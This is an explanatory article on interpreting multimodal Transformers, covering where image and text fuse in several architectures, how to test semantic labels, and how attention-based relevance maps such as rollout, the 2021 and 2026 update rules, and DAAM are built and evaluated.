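# Semantic interpretation of multimodal Transformer models

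## How multimodal Transformers fuse images and text, and what it means to label their parts

A multimodal Transformer is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of data, most often images and text, and combines them inside its layers. Such models answer questions about photographs, write captions and generate pictures from written prompts. Between input and output, they represent all of this data as lists of numbers. Semantic interpretation is the attempt to attach human-readable meanings to those numbers, such as "this part finds objects" or "this vector means clocks". In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) give several practical reasons for this work, including editing what a model has learned and reducing its reliance on spurious correlations, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer.

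Labeling the parts of a multimodal Transformer is harder than labeling those of a text-only model because the network mixes two kinds of input. A vector deep inside the network may be a fused representation, which carries information from both words and pixels. A one-word description of that vector can be true but leave out the information from one of the inputs. It therefore helps to know where the mixing starts before judging whether a description is right.

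### Tokens, layers and attention

A Transformer processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. A text token represents a word or part of a word, and an image token represents a region of the image, usually one square in a regular grid of patches. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first Transformer, which was built for translation, and later models keep its basic layer. In that layer, an attention sub-layer moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token separately.

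Each sub-layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a token's vector is a running total of what all the layers so far have contributed. Interpretability researchers call this total the residual stream. They can treat a component as a separable part because removing its output from the sum leaves the other terms in place. This holds only roughly, because a normalisation step rescales the total and later layers react to the change. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of studies from 2020 to early 2024, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) point out that the connections that carry a token's vector past each sub-layer account for a significant share of the information flow, and that explanation methods have hardly examined them.

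Attention itself works by matching. For every token that gathers information, the layer computes a query vector. For every token that can supply information, it computes a key and a value. The fit between a query and a key determines how much of the value gets through:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer; each projected a token's 512 numbers down to 64, and another learned matrix combined the eight results. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. In cross-attention,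 which some papers call co-attention, the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another.

This example uses invented numbers to show one step of cross-attention from text to image. The word "dog" in a question has the query vector $(2, 1, 0, 1)$, so $d=4$ and $\sqrt{d}=2$. The image has three patches.

| Patch | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
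|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) | (2.66, 0.00) |
| Grass | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) | (0.00, 0.49) |
| Sky | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (2, 2) | (0.18, 0.18) |

The weights are $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$, each divided by their sum, 11.107. Adding up the last column gives the head's output, $(2.84, 0.67)$. Suppose the head adds this output directly to two coordinates of the residual stream where the word "dog" already had $(1, 3)$. The result is the fused vector $(3.84, 3.67)$. Nobody can tell from those two numbers alone how much of them came from the sentence and how much from the picture.

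The table also shows why an attention weight is a poor measure of influence. If the value of the dog patch were $(0.4, 0)$, its weight would still be 0.665, but it would contribute only $(0.27, 0)$, less than the grass does. Values do vary in size in practice, and later computation may ignore one coordinate of the output and depend heavily on another. Lin and colleagues conclude from work on language models that attention should not be equated with explanation, though it remains useful for diagnosing errors and generating hypotheses.

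### Where fusion starts in five designs

The oldest of the five designs keeps two streams. Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, represented each image as 36 detected objects instead of a grid of patches, and each object by its appearance and the position of its bounding box. Nine layers process the sentence alone and five process the objects alone, followed by five cross-modality layers. In each cross-modality layer, words and objects attend to each other, then each stream attends to itself and passes through an MLP. Fusion therefore begins in the first cross-modality layer, in both streams. From that point on, even self-attention among the words works on fused input. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, classify such steps separately for this reason.

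*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) inserts a cross-attention layer into every block of a text encoder, between the self-attention and the MLP. Text tokens supply the queries, and image tokens supply the keys and values. Fusion begins in the first block and runs only from image to text, so the image tokens never depend on the question. During pre-training, the encoder that judges whether a text matches an image shares its cross-attention layers with the decoder that writes captions. The same head therefore serves two tasks, which matters for anyone labeling it.

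Image generators work in the other direction, from text to image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion starts from noise in a compressed version of the image and uses a U-Net to remove the noise over many steps. The U-Net is mostly convolutional and so not strictly a Transformer, but it uses the Transformer's cross-attention. The queries come from the partly denoised image, and the keys and values come from the encoded prompt. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the cross-attention layers sit at several levels of resolution, and each location in the image can attend to the relevant parts of the prompt. Fusion begins at the first cross-attention layer of the first denoising step. Every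 later step starts from an image that the prompt has already shaped, so after the first step every stage of the U-Net processes information from the text.

According to NVIDIA's model card *llama 3.2 11b vision instruct*, Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision by adding a separately trained adapter to Llama 3.1, a text model. The adapter is a series of cross-attention layers that feed in the image. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a design with one such layer after every fourth self-attention layer. The layers before the first cross-attention layer process only text. From there on, the original language layers, which were trained only on text, receive text vectors that contain image information, though the image itself never enters the text sequence.

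LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a learned matrix to project the output of an image encoder into the space of the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer MLP instead, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), and the language model receives the projected image and the words as one sequence. Image tokens and text tokens then attend to each other in the same layers, which is called joint self-attention. Gemma 3 handles images much as LLaVA does. Its encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging reduces these to 256 image tokens before the projection, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each image token therefore represents a square of sixteen patches.

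Joint self-attention allows fusion from the first layer of the language model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) states that even the model's local attention layers, which include the first layer, reach back 1,024 tokens. A short question after an image can therefore attend to all 256 image tokens at once. Language models of this kind generate text from left to right, and a mask stops text tokens from attending to anything after them. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports for the 4-billion-parameter version, but they still cannot attend to later text. As a result, image tokens can take in an instruction placed before the image but cannot take in a question placed after it, at any depth.

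The image encoders in LLaVA and Gemma 3 learned from pairs of images and captions, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains for CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA. Their output vectors already group pictures in ways that match language. These vectors do not count as fused, because for a given input they hold information only from the image. But finding a word-like meaning in one of them is not evidence that the language model put it there. The newer Gemma 4 12B has no image encoder and feeds patches of pixels directly to the decoder, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). In a model like that, the same layers work out what is in the picture and mix in the text.

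### What a semantic label claims

A semantic label is a claim that a description fits a component over some range of inputs. The component may be a head, a token at some layer, or a direction that an auxiliary network has learned, such as a sparse autoencoder (which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many) or a transcoder (which imitates an MLP layer). The label "Head 7 of layer 12 finds animals" leaves out the range, so a reader can't tell whether it holds for drawings as well as photographs, or when the question is about the weather. A researcher could write it after looking at twenty pictures of dogs or after checking a hundred thousand images. In a multimodal model, the range has to cover both the image and the text, because changing the question can change the state of a fused component even when the picture stays the same.

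Labels can also describe place, content or function. A place label identifies the image regions or words that mattered for an output. A relevance map is a set of place labels for one example, scoring each input token by its estimated contribution. A content label describes what a vector represents, as in "this image token means clocks". A function label describes what a component does with its input, as in "this head finds objects" or "this layer copies colour words into the answer".

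A head that gives a high weight to a patch with a dog in it does not necessarily produce an output that represents "dog", and it is not necessarily a dog detector. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The high weight could have nothing to do with dogs, because the patch might sit at a position that receives a lot of attention in every image.

Something similar happens in Llama 3.2 Vision. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) reports that, for a single input image, the model's cross-attention weights consistently concentrated on the same image positions whatever the text query was.

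That analysis summed the weights over all heads, so the attention weights of individual heads may still depend on the question. But a map built from the summed weights would highlight much the same places for "what colour is the car?" and "is it raining?", and a location label based on that map would be wrong for at least one of the questions.

A token's position also becomes a less reliable guide to its content in deeper layers. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) studied how three models, including Llama 3.2 Vision, read simple scatter plots. At the start of the image encoder, all the information about a data point is in the tokens at its position. In deeper layers, the information spreads to other tokens. After twenty layers, the vector at row 5, column 9 of the grid still corresponds to that position,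 but it may contain information about dots elsewhere in the plot, and some of the information about its own dot may have moved to other vectors.

### Four tests for a label

Kibria and colleagues found that the evaluation of explanations for multimodal models is largely unsystematic. One problem is that researchers use quite different tests, and success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

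The easiest test of a label is whether it is plausible, meaning that it is readable and matches what a person would expect. People can judge this by looking at the label, or a benchmark can compare it with human annotations. But a plausible label may not be faithful, that is, it may not describe what the model computes. For example, a person asked to explain the answer "dog" would point at the dog, but a map that highlights the most prominent object in every image would often highlight the dog too, regardless of what the model computes.

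Benchmark scores do not remove the problem, because a processing step outside the model can determine which method ranks higher. Cui and colleagues turned relevance maps for DETR, a Transformer that detects objects, into outlines and compared these with human-drawn outlines on 5,000 images. Their method scored 11.6 in average precision. When they added a step to make the maps noisier, the score rose to 13.2. They attribute the rise to the automatic threshold used to turn each map into an outline, which favours noisy maps. When they lowered the threshold to 0.3 times that level, the clean maps scored 8.9 and the noisy ones 7.3. They chose the new threshold because its outlines most resembled the original maps, but their own method wins under it, so the result hardly settles which method is better.

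Predicting responses to new inputs is a stricter test of a label. The researcher fixes the label first, then uses it to predict how the component will respond to inputs that weren't used to choose it. Accurate predictions show that the label describes the component's behavior over the range of the new inputs. The choice of these inputs matters a great deal. If every animal in the test set has fur, "finds animals" and "finds fur" lead to the same predictions, and the researcher needs pictures of fish or fur coats to distinguish the two labels.

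Accurately predicting a property from a model's internal vectors does not show that the model uses that information. Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple predictors of this kind, to recover the coordinates of data points, and tested them on combinations of coordinates absent from the training images. The probes could recover the correct coordinates from the image encoder even in cases where the model then answered incorrectly. The encoder held the information, but the rest of the model failed to use it properly. A probe can also rely on a pattern that the model does not use at all.

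To find out what information a model uses, researchers intervene on its internals. In ablation, they remove or weaken a component to see what the model loses. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match. In steering, they strengthen or weaken an internal direction to see whether the output changes as the direction's label predicts.

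A successful intervention shows that the component affects the output on the inputs tested, but does not by itself show that the description is right. If ablating a head makes the model worse at naming animals, the head may detect animals, or it may do something needed to answer every question. Measuring accuracy on questions about colour or number would help distinguish these explanations. If the ablation has no effect, the head may still detect animals, because another head may do the same job.

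Patching is more informative about content when the two runs differ in only one respect. Tartaglini and colleagues ran pairs of scatter plots with the same prompt and moved image-encoder vectors from one run to the other. When they swapped the tokens at the data points in the earliest layer, the answer changed to match every time, but swapping at that depth amounts to exchanging the pictures, so the perfect score is not evidence about how the model works. In later layers, where the test is informative, swapping a whole layer changed the answer more reliably than swapping only the data-point tokens or only the other tokens. This suggests that the answer depends on both groups together, which a label on a single token would not capture.

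Steering tests the description more directly. If a direction means "clocks", pushing the model's activations along it should bring clocks into the answer, and a mention of watches or lateness would count against the description. However, a large push can put the model into a state that no real input produces, and its behaviour there may not reflect what the direction normally does.

All three of these tests need a control. For an ablation, the control is removing the same number of heads, picked at random from the same layers. If removing ten random heads lowers accuracy nearly as much as removing the ten "animal" heads, the label explains very little. For steering, the control is a push of equal size in a random direction. If the chosen component has a larger effect than the control, the effect is specific to that component and not the result of any disturbance of that size. The label can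 still be wrong, because removing a head that detects fur would also lower accuracy on questions about dogs more than removing a random head.

An untrained control applies the same labelling procedure to a copy of the network with random weights. If the labels are equally convincing there, they reflect the procedure, the architecture or the test images rather than anything the model learned. In a multimodal model, it matters which weights the researcher randomises. If only LLaVA's language model is randomised, it still receives vectors from the trained image encoder that group dogs with dogs, so a labelling method could find "dog" tokens even though the language model has learned nothing. Randomising the encoder too removes the grouping it learned, but then the comparison can't show whether the labels in the trained system depend on the encoder or the language model.

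## Relevance maps in LXMERT: which words and image regions an answer rests on

LXMERT answers a question about a photograph using the words of the question and 36 objects detected in the image. The method of making a relevance map for an answer that takes the least computation is to use the cross-attention weights as the relevance scores. If most of the attention weight from the word "dog" is on one object's bounding box, the researcher concludes that the word refers to that object.

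In *Attention as Grounding*, Ilinykh and Dobnik (2022) measured how well this works in a related Transformer that writes paragraph-long descriptions of rooms. Like LXMERT, the model represents an image as 36 detected objects. It has six cross-attention layers with eight heads each. They fed it descriptions written by people and computed, for every head, the share of each noun phrase's attention that went to the object the phrase names, such as "a red chair". The average share was 16% in the first layer and reached 29% in the deeper layers. The most focused head, in the last layer, reached 33%.

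Attention spread evenly over 36 objects would give each about 3%, so these heads do favour the named object, although even the best of them puts two thirds of its attention elsewhere. The percentages are rough because Ilinykh and Dobnik had no hand-made links between phrases and objects for the whole test set. They instead linked each phrase to the object whose detector label was closest in meaning, and this method was right only 44% of the time on ten descriptions that they had also linked by hand. Wrong links could raise or lower the percentages, but they don't easily explain the rise with depth, since the same links apply at every layer. For words about spatial relations, such as "next to", the attention was spread over many heads and much harder to interpret.

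A share of 33% shows that a head associates a phrase with a box, but not that the model's output depended on the box.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have debated this gap in text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with one attention layer on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. One such measure is the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Its rank correlation with attention averaged about 0.4 on one set of film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the attention fell mainly on "waste", but the prediction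 stayed the same when Jain and Wallace substituted weights that fell mainly on "was".

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each review, independently of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not refute it.

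They then tested whether the weights carry usable information. They fixed the weights from a trained network in a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On IMDb film reviews, the simple model scored 0.905 (F1, a measure of accuracy) with those weights and 0.863 with equal weights. With adversarial weights, which they had trained a second network to produce, it scored 0.700. But on hospital notes about anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the premise of the dispute. It argues that saliency methods are designed to find out which input tokens mattered, and that there is no clear reason to prefer attention for this purpose.

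When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that encodes each word by itself, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.7 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. A recurrent network blends each word with its neighbours before attention acts on it, so a high weight on the position of "waste" may pass on information from other words. This matters for Transformers because they repeat this blending at every layer.

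### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of this mixing. They trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They scored each word's importance by blanking out one word at a time and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The correlation between these scores and the raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in layers two to four, and 0.29 in the last layer.

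Their main remedy is attention rollout. It averages the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $W_l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the part of each vector that skips the attention step, and multiplies the layers together:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Each entry of the product adds up every path by which an input token could reach a given position. In the last layer, the correlation with the blanking scores rose from 0.29 for raw attention to 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where gradients replaced the blanking scores, both methods correlated poorly, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

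Abnar and Zuidema caution that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. It ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, and it weights all heads equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as describing the propagation encoded in the matrices, not how the hidden states actually evolve.

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compares cross-attention with saliency maps in models that transcribe or translate speech. Cross-attention accounted for about half of the input's relevance. Comparing it with the relevance of the encoder's outputs excludes the encoder's own mixing, but cross-attention still accounted for only 52–75% at best, so mixing isn't the only problem.

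Rollout also falls short for LXMERT because it has no rule for attention between two sequences and gives the same map whether the researcher wants to explain the answer "yes" or "no".

### The 2021 update rules

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, filled both gaps. Their method runs the model once, computes the gradients of the chosen answer's score, and goes through the attention layers from first to last, updating four matrices. $R^{tt}$ records how much each word has contributed to each text position, and $R^{ii}$ does the same for image tokens. $R^{ti}$ records how much each image token has contributed to each text position, and $R^{it}$ records how much each word has contributed to each image position. Before the first layer, each token contains only its own information, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$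 start as identity matrices and the other two start at zero.

The first step at each layer is to combine the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

Here $A$ is a head's attention map, $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each weight in the map, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The product of a weight and its gradient is a linear estimate of how much the score would drop if the weight were zero, so a head that attends strongly to something irrelevant to the answer adds little to the average.

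For a self-attention layer over the text, the updates are

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}$$

The first update is close to rollout. The second is needed in LXMERT's cross-modality layers, where words already hold information from the image and pass it on to other words.

For a co-attention layer in which text queries the image, the updates are

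$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}$$

The bars on $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ denote a normalisation that subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues introduced it because multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated values small. Without it, the contributions from other tokens would be very small next to the 1 that represents the token itself. The same rules apply, with text and image swapped, when the queries come from the image and the keys from the text.

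LXMERT bases its answer on a special token called CLS at the start of the question. The CLS row of $R^{ti}$ is the relevance map over the image, and the CLS row of $R^{tt}$ is the relevance map over the words. Kibria and colleagues point out that the update rules initially treat all tokens as equally important, and describe a later variant that weights the updates by each token's attribution.

### The 2026 revision, and one layer worked with both rules

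Cui and colleagues object that the co-attention update for $R^{ti}$ is only defined, with no argument for why it should take that form. In their view, the attention map already reflects how the two sources interact, so an explanation only has to track how much of each source ends up in each vector. They drop the normalisation and the text matrix on the left, which leaves

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ii}$$

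Their general formula adds the identity matrix to $\bar{A}$, which is impossible when the question and the image have different numbers of tokens. Their comparison with the 2021 method uses $\bar{A}$ alone, as does the example here.

Suppose two words attend to two image patches, and no image information has reached the text yet:

$$\bar{A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1\\0.2&0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad R^{ii}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.1\\0&1.3\end{pmatrix},\quad R^{tt}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

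Under the 2026 rule, the first word gets $0.6\times1.2+0.1\times0=0.72$ from patch 1 and $0.6\times0.1+0.1\times1.3=0.19$ from patch 2.

The 2021 rule normalises first. Subtracting the identity from $R^{ii}$ leaves the rows $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0, 0.3)$. Dividing each by its sum gives $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0, 1)$, and adding the identity back gives $(1.67, 0.33)$ and $(0, 2)$. The text matrix is already the identity, so normalising doesn't change it. The first word then gets $0.6\times1.67+0.1\times0=1.00$ from patch 1 and $0.6\times0.33+0.1\times2=0.40$ from patch 2.

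| How the first word's scores are computed | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
| 2026 rule | 0.72 | 0.19 | 79% |
| 2021 rule | 1.00 | 0.40 | 71% |

The normalisation causes most of the difference between the two rules. It enlarges the small contributions that patches received from each other in earlier layers, which spreads the relevance more widely over the image. For example, it raises patch 2's contribution to patch 1 from 0.1 to 0.33.

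The text matrix can spread it further. Suppose the second word had earlier absorbed information only from the first word. After normalisation and transposition, the text matrix adds the second word's row, $(0.33, 0.67)$, to the first word's, which becomes $(1.33, 1.07)$, and patch 1's share falls to 56%. The older rule thus credits the first word with patches that the second word attended to, although information flowed from the first word to the second. Under the 2026 rule the share stays at 79%. This seems a fair reason to doubt the older rule, but the argument concerns only how the rules assign relevance, and there is no true value to check either percentage against.

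Cui and colleagues also offer three ways to use the gradient. The positive correction keeps only the weights that raise the answer's score, and it gives the same $\bar{A}$ as in 2021, because attention weights are never negative. The full correction also keeps negative contributions and lets them cancel positive ones across layers. The absolute correction measures how strongly a weight affects the score, ignoring the sign, so its map shows what the model attends to without distinguishing evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

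### Object outlines and the choice of threshold

Both groups ran the comparison with human-drawn outlines on DETR, the object detector, which takes no text. Its decoder starts from a set of object queries that each gather information from the encoded image, so each detected object has its own map. Otsu's method sets the automatic threshold by finding the value that best separates a set of numbers into two groups.

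| Average precision on 5,000 images | Otsu threshold | 0.3 × Otsu threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 rules | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| 2026 rule, positive correction | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| 2026 rule, absolute correction | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| 2026 rule, positive correction, with "noise link" | 13.2 | 7.3 |

Cui and colleagues made their own maps noisier by adding a step they call the "noise link", which serves the same function as the normalisation in the 2021 rules. With this step, their maps looked just like those from the 2021 rules. They conclude that the normalisation adds noise and that the benchmark gives higher scores to noisier maps.

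Chefer and colleagues had already run almost the same comparison in reverse, by removing the normalisation from their own method. The score fell from 13.1 to 11.7, close to the 2026 rule's 11.6, and they took the drop as evidence that the normalisation helps. The two papers report consistent numbers but disagree about whether the outline score measures the quality of a map.

There is good reason to distrust the score, because it compares each map with a human outline of the whole object, and a detector may recognise a cat mostly from its head. A map focused sharply on the head would score lower than a blurrier map that happens to fill the cat's body. At a lower threshold, the focused map covers more of the cat while the blurry one spills into the background, which would explain why the ranking flips.

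Cui and colleagues chose the lower threshold to match their own pictures, so the results at that threshold aren't conclusive. If each method uses the better of its two thresholds, the 2021 rules still score highest, with 13.1 against 11.6 and 9.1. A fairer comparison would try many thresholds, or choose one for each method on a separate set of images.

The pictures also don't show which map is more faithful. In one example, the 2021 map for an oven also highlights a pizza, and the 2026 map does not. Cui and colleagues count the pizza as noise, but a pizza is decent evidence that the large box around it is an oven, and DETR may well have used it.

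### Removing tokens to test the maps

A more direct way to evaluate a map is to test whether the answer depends on what it highlights. Chefer and colleagues took 10,000 random questions from a visual question answering dataset and gradually removed LXMERT's input tokens, measuring accuracy at each step. They did this once starting with the most relevant tokens and once starting with the least relevant. If the map is good, accuracy should drop sharply early in the first run and stay high for longer in the second. The area under the accuracy curve summarises each run.

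| Method | Image tokens, least relevant first (higher is better) | Image tokens, most relevant first (lower is better) | Words, least relevant first (higher is better) | Words, most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 rules | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| 2021 rules without normalisation | 62.49 | 50.60 | 48.64 | 21.59 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
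| Raw attention, last layer | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

Transformer attribution, an earlier method also by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, uses gradients but has no proper rule for co-attention. Rollout, which did well on verb agreement, does worse than raw attention in all four columns. It even ranks the words backwards, since removing those it ranks lowest does more damage than removing those it ranks highest. Chefer and colleagues had to adapt rollout to co-attention, so their adaptation may explain part of the failure. Still, the methods that use gradients across all the layers rank the words far better, which suggests that tracing paths through the layers isn't enough without measuring how each path affects the answer.

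The image results are closer together. LXMERT can often answer from the question alone, so accuracy stays above zero even with every image token removed. With the 2021 rules, accuracy also holds up well after more than 80% of the image tokens are removed, which leaves about seven objects. Chefer and colleagues also tried dropping the normalisation, or leaving the self-attention matrices out of the co-attention rule, and the image scores changed little. Dropping the normalisation made one image score slightly worse and the other slightly better. They suggest that the single most relevant object usually stays the same under these two changes and is enough to answer the question. If so, the test can hardly distinguish these versions from the full rules.

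Cui and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 questions but present the results "for reference only". They say that the curves do not fully show the advantage of their method, especially when the least relevant image tokens are removed first. This weak result should count against the claim that the new maps are more accurate. Their caution is consistent with their doubts about benchmarks, but their objection to the outline score was specific to how its threshold treats noisy maps, and token removal has no such threshold.

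Some of the accuracy lost when tokens are removed may be a reaction to strange input, because LXMERT never trained on images with most of their objects missing. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) argues that the widely used tests of this kind have pitfalls and proposes a different faithfulness score. The 2021 comparison also lacks a random removal order as a baseline. *AnswerMap* (2026) includes a similar control. It deletes either the region that a map identifies or a random region of the same size, asks the question again, and compares how often the answer changes. *FastRM* (2024) applied the two removal orders to relevance maps for models that generate their answers as text. None of these tests shows which part of the network produced the answer. To find that, researchers have to intervene on the attention heads, as later work on BLIP does.

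*Towards Grounded Visual Spatial Reasoning in Multi-Modal Vision Language Models* (2023) applies the 2021 rules to LXMERT's judgments of statements about where objects are, such as whether one thing is under another. In two of the four correct judgments it shows, the maps for both objects highlight irrelevant parts of the image. The paper takes this as a sign that LXMERT's grasp of the objects is inconsistent, but the maps could equally be wrong about what LXMERT used. A control like the one in *AnswerMap* would help test this. If deleting the irrelevant regions changed the answer more than deleting random ones did, that would support the paper's interpretation.

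### From maps to meanings

Cui and colleagues go beyond marking locations to what they call semantic interpretation. They take the CLS row of the text map, with the absolute correction, at the end of LXMERT's nine language layers, before any fusion. In their examples, this row highlights the words a person would pick as the point of the question, which they call its semantic focus. The image side has no CLS token at that stage, so they add up the attention each object receives, and the resulting maps highlight the main things in the picture. They conclude that LXMERT first extracts features from each source and then aligns them.

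That conclusion adds little, because LXMERT's architecture keeps the two sources separate until the cross-modality layers. The claim about semantic focus is more interesting but less certain. The attention weights in the language layers depend only on the question, but the gradients also depend on the image, because they are computed from an answer that used both. The same question could therefore get a different "focus" with a different image. Testing the same question with different images would show how much of the map depends on the question alone, but Cui and colleagues give only selected examples.

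They acknowledge that the final text maps are hard to judge because the maps blend meaning and grammar, and say that nobody can evaluate them directly as one can image maps. They infer that their text maps are better because their image maps are better and the method processes images and text alike. The token-removal results weaken this inference. Transformer attribution performs clearly worse than the 2021 rules on images but almost as well on words, so better image maps do not imply better text maps. Removing the normalisation, one of the main changes that Cui and colleagues made, changes the word scores by less than 0.1. Token removal also tests word maps directly, whether or not a person can interpret them.

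They use the full correction to find which regions pushed the model toward one answer and away from another, a method they call logical inspection. They first took the gradient of a single answer's score (its logit) but found the maps hard to understand. They then took the gradient of a difference, such as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". A region that raises both scores equally cancels out in this difference.

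One picture from Cui and colleagues shows a zebra and an elephant. For the question "is there a zebra?", the zebra's region favours "yes" and the elephant's favours "no". For "is there a zebra and a dog?", LXMERT correctly answers "no", and each region favours the same answer as before. Cui and colleagues explain this by saying that the model classifies the elephant as not a dog.

The map shows that the elephant's region pushed toward "no", but it doesn't show why, so that part of the explanation is their interpretation. The region pushed the same way in both questions, so LXMERT might lean toward "no" whenever a large object fails to match a word in the question, or whenever it sees this elephant. Asking "is there an elephant?" would help to distinguish these possibilities, since the region should then push toward "yes" unless this elephant always pushes LXMERT toward "no".

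The choice of formula is also too loose. Cui and colleagues say that any function of the two logits will do if it guides the gradient effectively, and they offer the ratio of the two as an alternative. But logits can be negative. If the logit for "yes" is 4 and the logit for "no" is −2, raising either one lowers the ratio, so evidence for "yes" and evidence for "no" get the same sign and the map no longer separates them. They preferred the difference to the single logit after seeing that its maps matched the logic they expected. A model with faulty logic might not have produced matching maps under any formula, and a researcher who chooses a formula this way could miss the fault.

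## Cross-attention heads matched to visual concepts in image generators

Unlike LXMERT, an image generator such as Stable Diffusion takes words as input and produces a picture, so a map for the word "monkey" should show which parts of the generated picture the word influenced. The usual tools for making such a map, gradients and small changes to the input, work badly here. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, point out that gradients would need a separate backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step. In their pilot experiments, even minor changes to the input produced a significantly different image. They used the cross-attention weights instead.

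### Adding up attention over a whole run

Because the queries in the U-Net's cross-attention come from the image, the softmax divides each location's attention among the words of the prompt. One word's share at every location makes a coarse heat map, and a single run produces such a map for every head, layer and time step. DAAM, short for diffusion attentive attribution maps, enlarges all of them to the size of the picture and adds them up:

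$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t,\,l,\,h}\tilde F_{t,l,h,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F_{t,l,h,k}$ is the enlarged map for word $k$ from head $h$ of layer $l$ at time step $t$. DAAM turns the sum into an outline by keeping the locations where the sum is at least some fraction of its maximum, such as 40%. Averaging the maps instead of adding them would give the same outline.

Tang and colleagues tested the maps on 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, half generated from ordinary photo captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped at random. Two annotators outlined the objects that the prompts named. Each map's score was its intersection over union (IoU) with the outline, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. On the ordinary captions, the maps averaged 60.7 out of 100 over all nouns. A mask over the whole picture scored 21.1, and CLIPSeg, a model trained on outlines, scored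 71.6. For words with no clear outline, such as "running", the researchers asked people to rate the maps. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives were rated close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". The researchers present these ratings only as evidence that the maps are plausible.

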